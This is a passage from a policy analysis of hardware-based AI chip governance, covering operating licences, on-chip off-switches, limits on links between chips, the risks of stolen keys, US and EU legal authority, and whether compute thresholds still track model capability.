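The meter runs at the same rate whatever the chip computes, so the licence controls only whether the chip works at all. A regulator could not use it to allow inference while forbidding training. The licence is easier to build than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because those had to detect a particular kind of work.

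Such a licence works better for export controls than for compute thresholds. The server in the Malaysian example would stop working soon after it reached Shenzhen, unless the smuggler kept obtaining licences under false pretences. Once an inspector found that the server was missing, the regulator would stop issuing licences for it.

Short licences give the regulator quicker control but need more renewals, and a chip may not have room to record many of them. Petrie guesses that the secure memory on existing chips has tens or hundreds of unused bits. If a chip could record 100 licences, each would have to last about 18 days for the chip to work for five years. Restarts would use up some of those licences early, because a chip that loses power loses the rest of its current licence.

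### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

Ansari reports that in RAND's "offline licensing" design, a chip falls to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. The 10^26 FLOP training run in the earlier example would then take 9,000 days, or nearly 25 years, instead of 90 days. A server with eight unlicensed chips would do less than a tenth of the work of one licensed chip.

If a chip slowed down instead of stopping, an owner whose licence lapsed by mistake could presumably still test the machine, save data and ask for a new licence. Slowing is therefore safer than stopping, but only slightly safer for a service with customers waiting, because a chatbot that answers a hundred times more slowly is useless to most of them.

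RAND pointed to Intel On Demand as a similar commercial product. Intel sold some Xeon server processors with built-in accelerators switched off, and customers could pay to activate them, either permanently or by usage. Server owners complained that Intel was charging them twice for the same circuits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*. Intel appears to have abandoned the project. It archived the public code on 10 November 2025, according to TechSpot.

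On Demand showed that a large manufacturer could sell processors with functions that depend on a licence. It is poor evidence that customers would accept an operating licence, because it locked only optional extras. The idea was unpopular even though customers who never paid still had a working processor.

Chip makers might be more willing to accept operating licences if doing so let them sell to more customers. Petrie suggests that governments could allow sales of licensed chips to customers whom export controls now exclude, since the government could still cut off those chips later.

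struct (2024), a blogger on hardware security, compares hardware controls on AI to digital rights management, the locks that publishers put on films and games. The comparison is useful because in both cases the lock has to work against the person who owns the device.

### Off-switches spread across the chip

A firmware lock relies on a few components, so an attacker who defeats one of them may unlock the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into future chips instead. Each block controls a simple but necessary operation, such as adding numbers or routing data, and performs it only while it has an allowance. An attacker would have to get past most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

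To renew its allowance, a block generates a random number, which the owner passes to the licensing authority. The authority signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits. The main design keeps no secrets in the block, so an attacker has none to extract.

Petrie calls this a dead man's switch, because the chip stops unless somebody keeps authorising it. The alternative, a command to switch off, might never reach a chip that a smuggler had disconnected from the internet and shielded from radio signals.

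The blocks would be small. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, mostly to check signatures, and an H100 has 80 billion:

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.005, or 0.5%

Petrie treats this as the share of the chip's area too, which is roughly right if the blocks are as densely packed as the rest of the chip. Ansari thinks the budget of 40,000 may be too small once designers add the protections that smartcards and payment terminals need. Even at four times that size, the blocks would take up only 2% of the chip. The design work may cost more than the silicon, because engineers would have to fit thousands of blocks into a crowded layout. A flaw in the blocks could also stop a chip whose owner had a valid licence.

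### Limits on links between chips

Heim and colleagues preferred limiting the links between chips to banning exports. These limits are meant to stop buyers from combining thousands of chips to train a leading AI model.

Ansari describes a proposal, prompted by a BIS request for comments, that would limit a chip to exchanging less than 1 gigabyte a second with anything outside its authorised group, or pod. RAND's version, "Fixed Set", would allow fast links only among a set of chips authorised in advance.

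How much a link limit slows training depends on how often the chips have to exchange results. If each chip does five seconds of arithmetic and then sends 10 GB to chips in other pods, each step takes 5.2 seconds over a link of 50 GB a second. At 1 GB a second it takes 15 seconds, almost three times as long. But if the developer can exchange the same amount only once every 100 steps, the slow link adds just 2% to the training time. Methods for training across distant sites work this way, and Ansari cites researchers who call the long-term usefulness of link limits "increasingly questionable".

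Ansari rates limits built into the chip as speculative, and says nobody has published an analysis of what limit would prevent the largest training runs while still allowing ordinary scientific computing. One advantage of such a limit over a licence is that, if the manufacturer fixes it permanently at the factory, nobody can use it later to stop a chip.

### Representative Foster's plan

Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, wanted more than location checks from the start. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) described his plan for one set of rules to track exported chips and another to prevent them from starting up if they were not properly licensed under the export controls. Reuters noted that a start-up block would be harder to build than location checks. Foster, who has designed several chips, thought it was time to ask manufacturers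 how they would do it.

The Chip Security Act made only the first set of rules compulsory, and Foster's planned bill for 2027 would return to the second.

Newsroom America described the plan in November 2026 as a licence verified before a chip could connect, which leaves open how much power the licence would give the government. If a chip needed permission only once, a smuggler could have it approved in Malaysia and then move it to China. A licence that expired would prevent this, but the owner would depend on the government for as long as the chip was in use.

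It is also unclear whether the bill would cover chips in American data centres. If it did, it could apply to developers that export controls do not cover.

### What a stolen key or a faulty update could do

Nvidia's main objection to kill switches is that hackers would eventually use them. How much damage hackers could do with a stolen key depends on what it controls. A faulty update sent out by mistake can also reach as many chips as an attack.

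| Function | If somebody steals the key | If the software or server is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Signed location reply | The thief can answer in one chip's name | Honest owners fail the check, but their chips keep running |
| Firmware update | The thief can write firmware that many chips would accept | Chips may malfunction until the manufacturer issues another version |
| Remote stop command | The thief can stop every chip that receives the command | Chips may stop without warning |
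| Operating licence | The thief can issue licences to anyone | Chips stop or slow down once they have spent their allowance |

The backdoor objection is weak against location replies, because someone who stole the key used for them could fake evidence about a chip but could not switch it off. The theft would do more harm if the chip used the same key to prove its identity to customers before they sent it confidential data, which is a good reason to use separate keys.

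The manufacturer's firmware key is far more dangerous, but it already exists, because an H100 checks its firmware's signature when it starts. Anyone who stole the key could sign their own firmware to pass this check, whether or not a government required location checks. The thief would still have to get the firmware onto the chips, and owners can normally delay installing a new version.

A proposal from Petrie and colleagues would take away some of that choice. Their guarantee processor, the independent monitor beside the AI chip, could block the chip unless the owner installed updates regularly, such as every three months. Owners would get security fixes quickly, but a bad update could also reach every chip within three months. If the update prevented a return to the previous version, owners would have to wait for the manufacturer to repair it.

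Nvidia's warning applies best to a remote stop command, since one stolen key could shut down many data centres at once. With an operating licence, the key can only grant permission, so a thief could let forbidden chips run but could not use the key to stop anyone else's. To stop chips, an attacker would have to keep new licences from arriving until the old ones ran out, or destroy every copy of the key. Petrie acknowledges that losing every copy would disable the chips permanently.

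The equipment at risk also depends on which chips the rule covers. If only data-centre chips needed a licence, most of the scanners and cars in Nvidia's warning would probably be unaffected, but a hospital that relied on a cloud service would still be at risk.

The licensing authority is a more serious concern for a foreign buyer because it can legally stop the chips by not renewing their licences. Nvidia could deny China's accusation that the H20 had a backdoor, but it could not offer buyers the same reassurance about a chip that needed regular permission from Washington.

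### Sharing control of the licences

Several authorities could share the power to issue licences. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from all of the regulators involved or from a fraction of them, such as two-thirds. If n authorities hold keys and a licence needs k signatures, a thief has to steal k keys to issue false licences. The number of authorities that have to refuse before the chips stop is

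n − k + 1

If a licence needs signatures from four of six authorities, a thief must steal four keys to issue a false one, and any three authorities can stop the chips by refusing to sign. Requiring all six signatures would make theft harder, but any one government could then shut down every chip by withholding its own. Rival countries would have to decide whether they feared false licences more than each other's veto.

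Joint control over training runs is a closely related idea, but according to Ansari, nobody has built a prototype or settled what should happen when one signatory does not reply. A simpler precaution is to use different keys for different batches of chips, so that a stolen key affects fewer chips.

Petrie would also keep chip makers from deciding who gets a licence, because they might approve a doubtful customer to avoid bad publicity. They could still distribute licences that a regulator had approved.

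### Renewal without a connection

Licences that last several days would give an owner time to repair a broken internet connection. If the repair took longer, the owner could use a satellite link or carry the licences in on a storage device, as Petrie suggests for the distributed off-switches.

A power cut would be more disruptive because each security block's allowance returns to zero when the chip loses power. In the main design, the block then needs a licence based on a new random number. A data centre would need fresh licences for every chip before it could resume work, perhaps while its internet connection was also down. The firmware version handles this better because a chip can keep unused licences in its memory. But owners who save up licences can also keep using their chips after the regulator has stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for evidence that a chip has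 used its old licences before issuing more.

Some sites have no internet connection. For the firmware version, the owner could email the regulator a list of chip numbers from another computer. The distributed off-switches would also require the blocks' random numbers to leave the building. Each number is 16 bytes, so 10,000 blocks would produce 160 kilobytes per chip, or about 5 GB for the 32,000 chips in the earlier example. This fits on a memory stick, but the security staff at a secret site might not want random-looking files to leave every few days, because they could conceal stolen data. Petrie raises the same concern about a file of only around 10 kilobytes.

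### Open designs

Petrie and colleagues want the guarantee processor to have an open-source design. This would let every country look for hidden functions, but it would not prove that the factory had followed the design. For the distributed off-switches, Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart and imaging a sample of finished chips.

These checks could help settle an accusation like China's against the H20, which is currently Nvidia's word against the regulator's. They would not reassure a buyer who objected to the licence itself, because the design would openly give a foreign authority the power to let the chip stop working.

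### Tamper evidence and tamper proofing

A tamper-proof chip would withstand any physical attack, whereas a tamper-evident chip only has to show afterwards that somebody attacked it. Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for governments, and compares it to the International Atomic Energy Agency's approach. A state can afford to attack its own chips, but it may hold back if inspectors would probably find out. For companies and criminals, Ansari would make it more expensive to break the lock than to obey the rule.

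Tamper evidence is useful only if someone inspects the chip. Inspectors could do this under a treaty, but nobody from BIS will visit a secret data centre in China to check for broken seals. The lock on a smuggled chip therefore has to withstand tampering without the help of inspections. In this respect, export controls are a harder case than a treaty with inspections.

The lock does not have to hold on every chip, because Petrie's main goal is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more. If unlocking a chip cost $10,000, a laboratory that wanted eight would pay $80,000, while a developer that wanted 32,000 would pay $320 million, on top of $960 million for the chips at $30,000 each. That price would deter some companies, but probably not a government that badly wanted the resulting model.

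No published test shows how much it would cost to defeat a chip's licensing controls. Ansari expects physical attacks on thousands of individual chips to be uneconomic even for a state, and worries more about sabotage during design or manufacture, which could affect a whole production run. RAND called for more research into keeping such controls secure when an adversary has the chip.

### How long it would take

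Petrie estimated in April 2024 that engineers could demonstrate firmware licences in about three months and produce a more robust version in six. In the best case, chips could be using them within a year, and better-protected hardware would follow in two to four years. Ansari cites a longer estimate for on-chip mechanisms, with 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide use.

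Four years may be too pessimistic if the measure is computing power. If the world's stock of computing power keeps doubling every nine months, as quarterly sales have, chips sold before the change would provide a quarter of it after 18 months and about 2.5% after four years.

But there would still be many of those older chips. If development began in January 2027 and took 18 months, the stock would have grown from about 20 million H100 equivalents in May 2026 to roughly 150 million before the first licensed chip went on sale. A 10^26 FLOP training run would need about one in 4,700 of them. Growth may well slow, but any delay would add to the number of chips without a lock, and their owners could keep using them until they broke down or became too expensive to run.

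A firmware update is the only way to make chips already in use require a licence, and it would work only on models with the necessary security features. Petrie suggests requiring the update by law where possible, or making it a condition of the warranty and of easier approval for future purchases. Neither approach would have much effect on chips already smuggled to China.

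## Legal limits on using chips as an enforcement point

American export law lets the Commerce Department impose many conditions on a company that buys AI chips in Malaysia, but it gives the department almost no authority over how companies use the same chips in Texas. A rule for American developers would need another legal basis, probably a new Act of Congress, and would face constitutional objections that most foreign buyers cannot raise.

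Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio gave an early account of these problems in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (2024). They thought governments could use chip firmware to check what developers were training, but expected disputes about privacy at home and sovereignty abroad. They proposed collecting only limited information, such as snapshots of a model's weights or whether a run had passed a threshold, and not the training data. Snapshots would still expose the weights, which are usually a developer's most valuable secret. Shavit's scheme leaves the weights with the owner and gives inspectors a hash to check.

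Bernabei and colleagues' main precedent is the 2016 dispute over whether Apple had to help the FBI get into a dead suspect's iPhone. They regard the legal question as open because the FBI found another way in before the court ruled. A judge in Brooklyn had refused a similar request that February. But both cases concerned the All Writs Act, a 1789 law on court orders, so neither shows whether Congress could pass a law requiring a monitoring function in chips.

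The article concludes that the main obstacle to regulation is political rather than technological. The lack of a suitable statute is also an obstacle to rules on domestic training.

### What export law covers

The Export Control Reform Act covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. The U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019) defines a transfer as a change in an item's use or user, so the Act can apply to a chip that never moves, such as when a Malaysian data centre hands its servers to a new customer. An American company that switches its chips in Texas from answering questions to training a very large model makes no export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country.

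The Act does cover some conduct inside the United States. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner there counts as an export, but that rule applies to information, not to the use of chips. The Act also controls what Americans do anywhere in connection with nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, and some foreign intelligence services, but that list does not include training a large model.

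The Commerce Department has broad powers over chips that go abroad. It can attach conditions to licences, demand information from Americans and foreigners, and require companies to identify controlled items. The Act doesn't mention location checks or usage logs, but both fit fairly easily under these powers.

rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* argues that BIS could go further. Under its proposal, a company in a higher-risk country could import the equivalent of 200 H100s a year without a licence, or 1,700 if the chips had certified security functions, which might include an operating licence. It cites a 2016 precedent, in which BIS exempted data from normal export rules if companies encrypted it well enough. The import allowance belonged to the AI Diffusion Rule, most of which BIS has now removed, but the argument about licence conditions does not depend on it.

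Export controls are harder to apply to remote use. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models for everyone. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the order's legal basis plausible but doubted that using a model remotely is itself an "export". Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* observed that officials were applying powers designed for separate transfers to a service that is always available. Renting a chip remotely raises the same question. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to settle it, and BIS's November rule avoids it by controlling the movement of chips.

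### What the 2023 order relied on

President Biden's order needed two other statutes. Its identity checks for foreign cloud customers relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which requires an emergency that comes largely from abroad. Its reporting requirement for large training runs relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law about supplies for national defence. The order did not specify which part of that Act it was using. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 legal memorandum, and the Congressional Research Service both point to Title VII, which lets the government collect information from industry.

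Officials had mostly used that power for one-off surveys of defence industries, so a continuing duty to report was unusual. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, a member from South Carolina cited 20 state attorneys general who thought the duty had no legal basis. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* also said the duty violated developers' privacy and property rights. LawAI considered the public arguments against the order's legality weak, but no court tested them before President Trump revoked the order.

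A president might try to use the Defense Production Act more broadly. Title I allows the government to allocate materials, and LawAI suggests that officials could in theory give scarce chips only to companies that met safety conditions. Nobody has used the allocation power since the Cold War, and LawAI thinks this use unlikely. The Act's latest extension ran to September 2026, according to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), so a new order would depend on Congress renewing it again. LawAI says plainly that existing law could not support a full licensing system for AI.

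### After *Loper Bright*

Until 2024, under a doctrine called Chevron deference, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (Bullock, 2024) gives the example of a law on "small electric motors", which a court let the Department of Energy apply to motors of up to three horsepower because that was one reasonable reading. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves which reading is best.

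The facts of that case closely resemble those of chip monitoring. The Commerce Department had required New England fishermen to pay for the observers who monitored their boats, which could cost them up to 20% of their returns. The statute did not specify that they had to pay, according to the law firm Wiley's *Supreme Court Overturns Chevron Deference in Loper Bright Decision*. A rule that made data centres install and pay for meters, under a law written long before AI models existed, would invite a similar lawsuit.

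Export rules have more protection from legal challenge. The U.S. Code exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its sections on public comment and judicial review. This lets BIS act quickly. Morrison Foerster reports that the remote-access rule took effect three days after BIS filed it on 16 November 2026. In *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021), states challenged new export rules for 3D-printed gun files, and a federal appeals court held that Congress had ruled out judicial review.

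A company can still argue that BIS has exceeded its powers. FedEx tried this in *Fed. Express Corp. v. U.S. Dep't of Commerce*, after BIS claimed it could penalise the company for unknowingly helping with illegal exports. FedEx lost in 2022, partly because the court deferred to the executive on national security.

This deference may not last. In a 2024 sanctions case, the government argued that it comes from the separation of powers and not from *Chevron* (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). But Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* notes that *Loper Bright* made no explicit exception for national security, and Beline's *Is Trade Special?* (2025) points out that the decision rested on the Constitution's structure as well as on the Administrative Procedure Act. Donohue (2026) finds courts increasingly unwilling to defer in areas that touch on security. Even so, a new use of the Defense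 Production Act against domestic developers looks far more vulnerable to legal challenge than a condition on an export licence.

### Searches and continuous monitoring

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and it protects business premises as well as homes. A developer could argue that a chip that continuously reports on its work amounts to a permanent search, without a warrant or any suspicion of wrongdoing. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week of someone's phone-location records. But that case was about a person's movements, and companies have weaker privacy rights.

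The government would probably reply that AI development is a closely regulated industry, in which inspectors do not need warrants. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed such inspections of car junkyards because the public interest was substantial, surprise visits were necessary and the law limited what inspectors could do. But in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it said it had recognised only four such industries: alcohol, firearms, mining and junkyards. It refused to add hotels, even though cities had licensed them for a very long time, and data centres have a much shorter history of regulation. The government's best argument is the comparison with mining, because the Court said that hotels, unlike the other four industries, pose no clear and significant risk to the public.

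The closest rulings again concern fishing. In *Mexican Gulf Fishing Company v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2023), a federal appeals court struck down a rule that made charter-boat owners install GPS trackers at their own expense. The court held that the fisheries statute did not authorise the trackers and that the department had failed to address the Fourth Amendment objection. The following year, a federal court in Maine upheld a tracking requirement for lobster boats because it considered lobster fishing closely regulated.

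A regulator can avoid much of this trouble by asking for less information. *Patel* allows the government to demand business records if the company can first ask a neutral official to review the demand. In 1974, the Supreme Court also upheld the duty of banks to report large transactions. Requiring a quarterly compute total, with a right to contest any further request, is therefore much safer legally than requiring a live feed from every chip.

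### Limits on training and the First Amendment

Developers might compare chips to a newspaper's paper and ink. Minnesota once taxed those materials, with an exemption that meant only the largest newspapers paid, and the Supreme Court struck down the tax in 1983 as a threat to free speech. A compute threshold similarly applies to a few large companies, whose models produce text for millions of readers.

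The government would answer that a threshold applies regardless of what a model is trained to say. Courts usually uphold a rule of this kind if it serves an important interest and doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary. In January 2025 the Supreme Court applied roughly this test to the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. It upheld the law on national-security grounds, although about 170 million Americans used TikTok. A training limit supported by good evidence would have a fair chance of being upheld, but no court appears to have ruled on one.

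Restrictions on publishing a finished model are more vulnerable to legal challenge. LawAI notes that courts in the 1990s struck down export rules against publishing encryption software. But the best-known appeals ruling is a weak precedent, because the court withdrew it for a rehearing and the government then relaxed the rules. LawAI also thinks model weights may get less protection than source code because people cannot read them.

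The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak, so it may restrict compulsory reports, depending on their content. The government would find it harder to demand a developer's opinion of how dangerous its model is than the number of chips in a cluster, which is the kind of plain fact businesses routinely report. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a California law that made social-media companies report how they defined hate speech and other disputed categories.

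### Disabling chips already sold

If a compulsory update stopped a $30,000 chip from working, its owner could claim that the government had taken private property without paying for it, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government owed compensation to raisin growers when it took part of their crop, so the protection covers movable goods as well as land.

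A regulator who limits how a chip can be used does not physically take it, and courts give the owners of movable goods less protection against new restrictions. The Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling eagle feathers that traders already owned, and in 2020 an appeals court rejected a claim over Maryland's ban on devices that make guns fire faster. A ban on one kind of training would probably survive under this reasoning. A complete shutdown would be less likely to survive, because a chip that cannot compute is worth very little.

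The Fifth Amendment also requires due process, which usually means a hearing before the government deprives someone of property. In an emergency, the hearing can come afterwards. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close dangerous mines at once, because the owners could get a prompt review. If a chip's operating licence expired automatically, its owner would need a similarly quick appeal, especially when a broken internet connection may have prevented renewal.

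Someone who buys a chip that already requires a licence has a weaker claim, because they never owned an unrestricted one. Foreign buyers abroad may have no constitutional claim at all, because the Supreme Court said in 2020 that foreign citizens outside American territory do not have rights under the US Constitution. An American cloud company has those rights even if its servers are in Malaysia. No court appears to have decided a case about a regulator disabling computers remotely.

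### Chinese and European law

A chip that complies with American rules can cause its owner to break local laws. When China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, it cited the country's cybersecurity, data-security and personal-information laws. The Data Security Law forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. BIS's licences for chips such as the H200 require the Chinese recipient to screen its remote users. If BIS then asked for the screening records, the recipient might have to choose between breaking Chinese law and losing its supply of chips. A timed location check is less of a problem because the chip sends back only a signed random number.

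The European Union has similar rules. Since September 2025, its Data Act has required cloud providers to take steps to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data held in the EU where that access would conflict with European law. This requirement could well cover records of a customer's chip use. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of digital products to prevent unauthorised access, limit the data the products collect and keep their essential functions available. A location check could probably meet these requirements. An operating licence controlled by the US government would be harder to defend, because its purpose is to allow the chip's essential functions to be disabled.

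Allies have also objected to the principle that American law still applies to American goods abroad. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. A Dutch court ordered an American-owned firm in the Netherlands to deliver its goods anyway, ruling that the United States had no jurisdiction over the sale. Reagan lifted the restrictions within months. Most companies still obey American export rules because they need American suppliers, but the case shows that an allied court may refuse to enforce those rules.

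More recent complaints are about dependence on the United States. Bernabei and colleagues quote a French government commission that accused President Biden's order of "reinforcing American dominance". CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* compares chip controls to the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or decided against buying, partly over fears of American control through its software. Cost was also a reason, so the comparison is weak evidence of how many customers would give up Nvidia's chips.

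### What the EU AI Act reaches

The Act's threshold applies to a model's total training compute, not to operations per second as Bernabei and colleagues describe it, so the duties fall on the model's developer. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also document the compute and energy used in training. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test a model through direct access, and order the developer to restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

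None of these powers lets the Commission order Nvidia to put a meter in a chip, or order a data centre to stop a training run. The Act's closest provision to a hardware rule requires developers of the riskiest models to secure the physical infrastructure the models run on. A developer that rents its chips would have to pass this duty on to their owner by contract. Google's data centres are covered in practice because Google is also a developer. Other EU laws require large data centres to protect their networks and report their energy use, but the energy reports do not show what anyone is training.

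The Act also applies mainly to models that reach the European market. If a developer trained a model above the threshold and used it only inside its American offices, the Commission would have little basis to intervene.

### One rule in three forms

Suppose the US government wants to require anyone starting a training run above 10^26 FLOP to notify the Commerce Department first, and to require the chips to keep a log so that officials can check compliance. It could write this rule in three ways.

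| | Condition of an export licence | Condition of a cloud contract | Duty on every domestic owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis today | Export Control Reform Act | Agreement between provider and customer; emergency powers for foreign customers | None that clearly fits |
| Who must obey | Owners and users of exported chips | Customers who rent | Everyone, including Google and Meta |
| Main legal risk | Conflict with foreign law | The Fourth Amendment, if the government compels the provider | Constitutional challenges to monitoring and shutdown |

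The export condition is the most likely to survive a legal challenge. The statute expressly allows conditions, courts have limited power to review them, and most of the foreign companies affected cannot invoke the US Constitution. A challenger could still argue that a limit on training has too little to do with preventing harmful exports, and this argument would be stronger if BIS applied the limit to a trusted company in Germany. The condition also would not cover any training runs in the United States.

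A cloud contract is nearly as secure legally if the provider chooses the terms, because the customer agrees to them. Consent also helps with the Stored Communications Act, which generally stops cloud companies from volunteering customer records to the government. That restriction is presumably part of the reason for the Cloud Security Act's provision on voluntary reports. But a customer who dislikes the terms can look for another provider. If the government made the terms compulsory, the provider would be searching on the government's behalf, and the Fourth Amendment would apply. The government could instead require the terms only of companies that want federal contracts. LawAI thinks courts would probably uphold such conditions.

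The domestic duty is the only one of the three that would cover a developer training on its own chips in the United States, but it currently has the weakest legal basis. Congress could provide a stronger one by passing a statute, since its power over interstate commerce almost certainly extends to large data centres. The notification requirement would then probably survive a legal challenge. The log requirement would be more likely to survive if the owner kept the log until an official asked for it and the owner had a chance to object. Bullock adds that Congress should expressly let the agency define terms such as "frontier model", so that courts review only whether the agency stayed within its discretion when it updates the threshold.

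## Does controlling chips still control AI?

A limit on training compute would fail if developers could build dangerous models without reaching it. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, a threshold used in several American laws and bills. How much this matters depends on the purpose of a rule. A government may want to restrain the first developer to reach some ability, keep that ability from later developers, or limit how many copies of a model anyone can run. Chip controls are weakening fastest against later developers, while running models at large scale still takes a great many chips.

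### Leading models below 10^26 FLOP

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms had dominated recent gains in ability, and that some Claude models below 10^26 FLOP had advanced the frontier. The post was a response to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that AI companies adopt common limits and stop at each one until they can monitor their models well enough. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the post by 机器之心, Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in future without any run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it did nothing to slow its own research.

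Other leading models have used more. Our World in Data reports Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, the highest figure in its database. About half of the notable models there have no figure, many of them among the newest leading models, so nobody outside the companies knows how common such runs are.

Anthropic's strongest models may also be above the threshold, since Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of them. Vladimir Nesov makes this point in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the LessWrong forum. Nesov supposes that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods developed since then are three times as efficient. On those assumptions, a developer would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it today, and more to match its successors. The numbers are an outsider's guesses, but the reasoning is sound. If the most dangerous abilities appear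 only in the largest models, a threshold can still apply to the first developer to reach them.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their threshold at 10^26 training operations, and 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for it to be lowered to 10^25. Researchers cited by Ansari recommended that the European Union raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. Both requests make sense because they serve different purposes. If the aim is to single out the few largest projects, the threshold has to rise as those projects grow. Covering every model with a particular ability requires lowering it as developers need less compute to reach that ability.

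### How quickly the requirement falls

The best-documented estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability, then related a model's place on the scale to its training compute:

C = k log F + b

Here C is the model's ability, F is its training compute, k is how much ability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the training methods. If methods improve by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same ability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The central estimates were 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k:

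e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The compute needed for a given ability therefore fell about sixfold a year. This estimate is very uncertain, mostly because k rests on three generations of Meta's Llama models. Two imply a fourfold or fivefold fall each year and the third implies a twentyfold fall, while the full range runs from no fall to fiftyfold. The method also assumes that small and large training runs benefit equally. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* used an older estimate of about threefold a year.

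Suppose an ability first appears in a model trained with exactly 10^26 FLOP. The table shows what it would take to reproduce it later.

| Fall per year | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time until it drops below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 20 times | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 9 months |
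| 50 times | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 | 7 months |

At the sixfold rate, the number of chips needed in the earlier example falls from 32,000 to about 5,300 after a year and 900 after two. To keep covering models with the same ability, a regulator would have to cut the threshold to a sixth of its level every year and supervise all the harmless models that the lower threshold brought in. A dollar also buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. Together, the two trends would reduce the cost of a $50 million training run to around $800,000 after two years.

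The effect on the first developer is smaller. Ho and colleagues found that leading models gained about 0.55 points of ability a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and that better methods alone would have produced about 0.3 points a year. A freeze on the size of training runs would have slowed the leaders by a little under half, assuming their research continued as before.

Progress may have sped up since then. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the main stage of its training, so a lower loss is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the evaluation group METR, that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. But 机器之心 notes that METR saw no comparable acceleration in the models' scores on a broad index of ability.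 The loss figures alone also cannot show how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from bigger training runs, so they give reason to doubt the sixfold figure but cannot replace it.

### Compute for research

The best reply to all this, also in Kaplan's post, is that compute remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers find better algorithms by running many experiments. They also use chips to generate training data and for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and learns from a score. A company could keep every run below 10^26 FLOP and still need hundreds of thousands of chips to work out how to design those runs.

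A rule on the first developer might therefore work better if it counted everything a company does with its chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting the share of compute that goes to research on new abilities. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. Each company would log the chip-hours, model, data and type of work for each job, and outsiders would audit the log.

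The limit would work differently from a threshold. A company with 500,000 of the chips in the earlier example has 1.08 billion chip-hours in 90 days. A fifth of that is 216 million, enough for three runs of 10^26 FLOP. The company could still train large models, but it would have much less computing power left for the experiments that make the next ones better.

Chips are a poor source of the evidence such a rule needs. A sensor on a power cable may detect training, but that training could be a safety experiment or a step towards a stronger model. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method could not withstand a company determined to cheat, but argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. Hardware would help mainly by showing that the log accounts for every chip. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already lists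 compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track.

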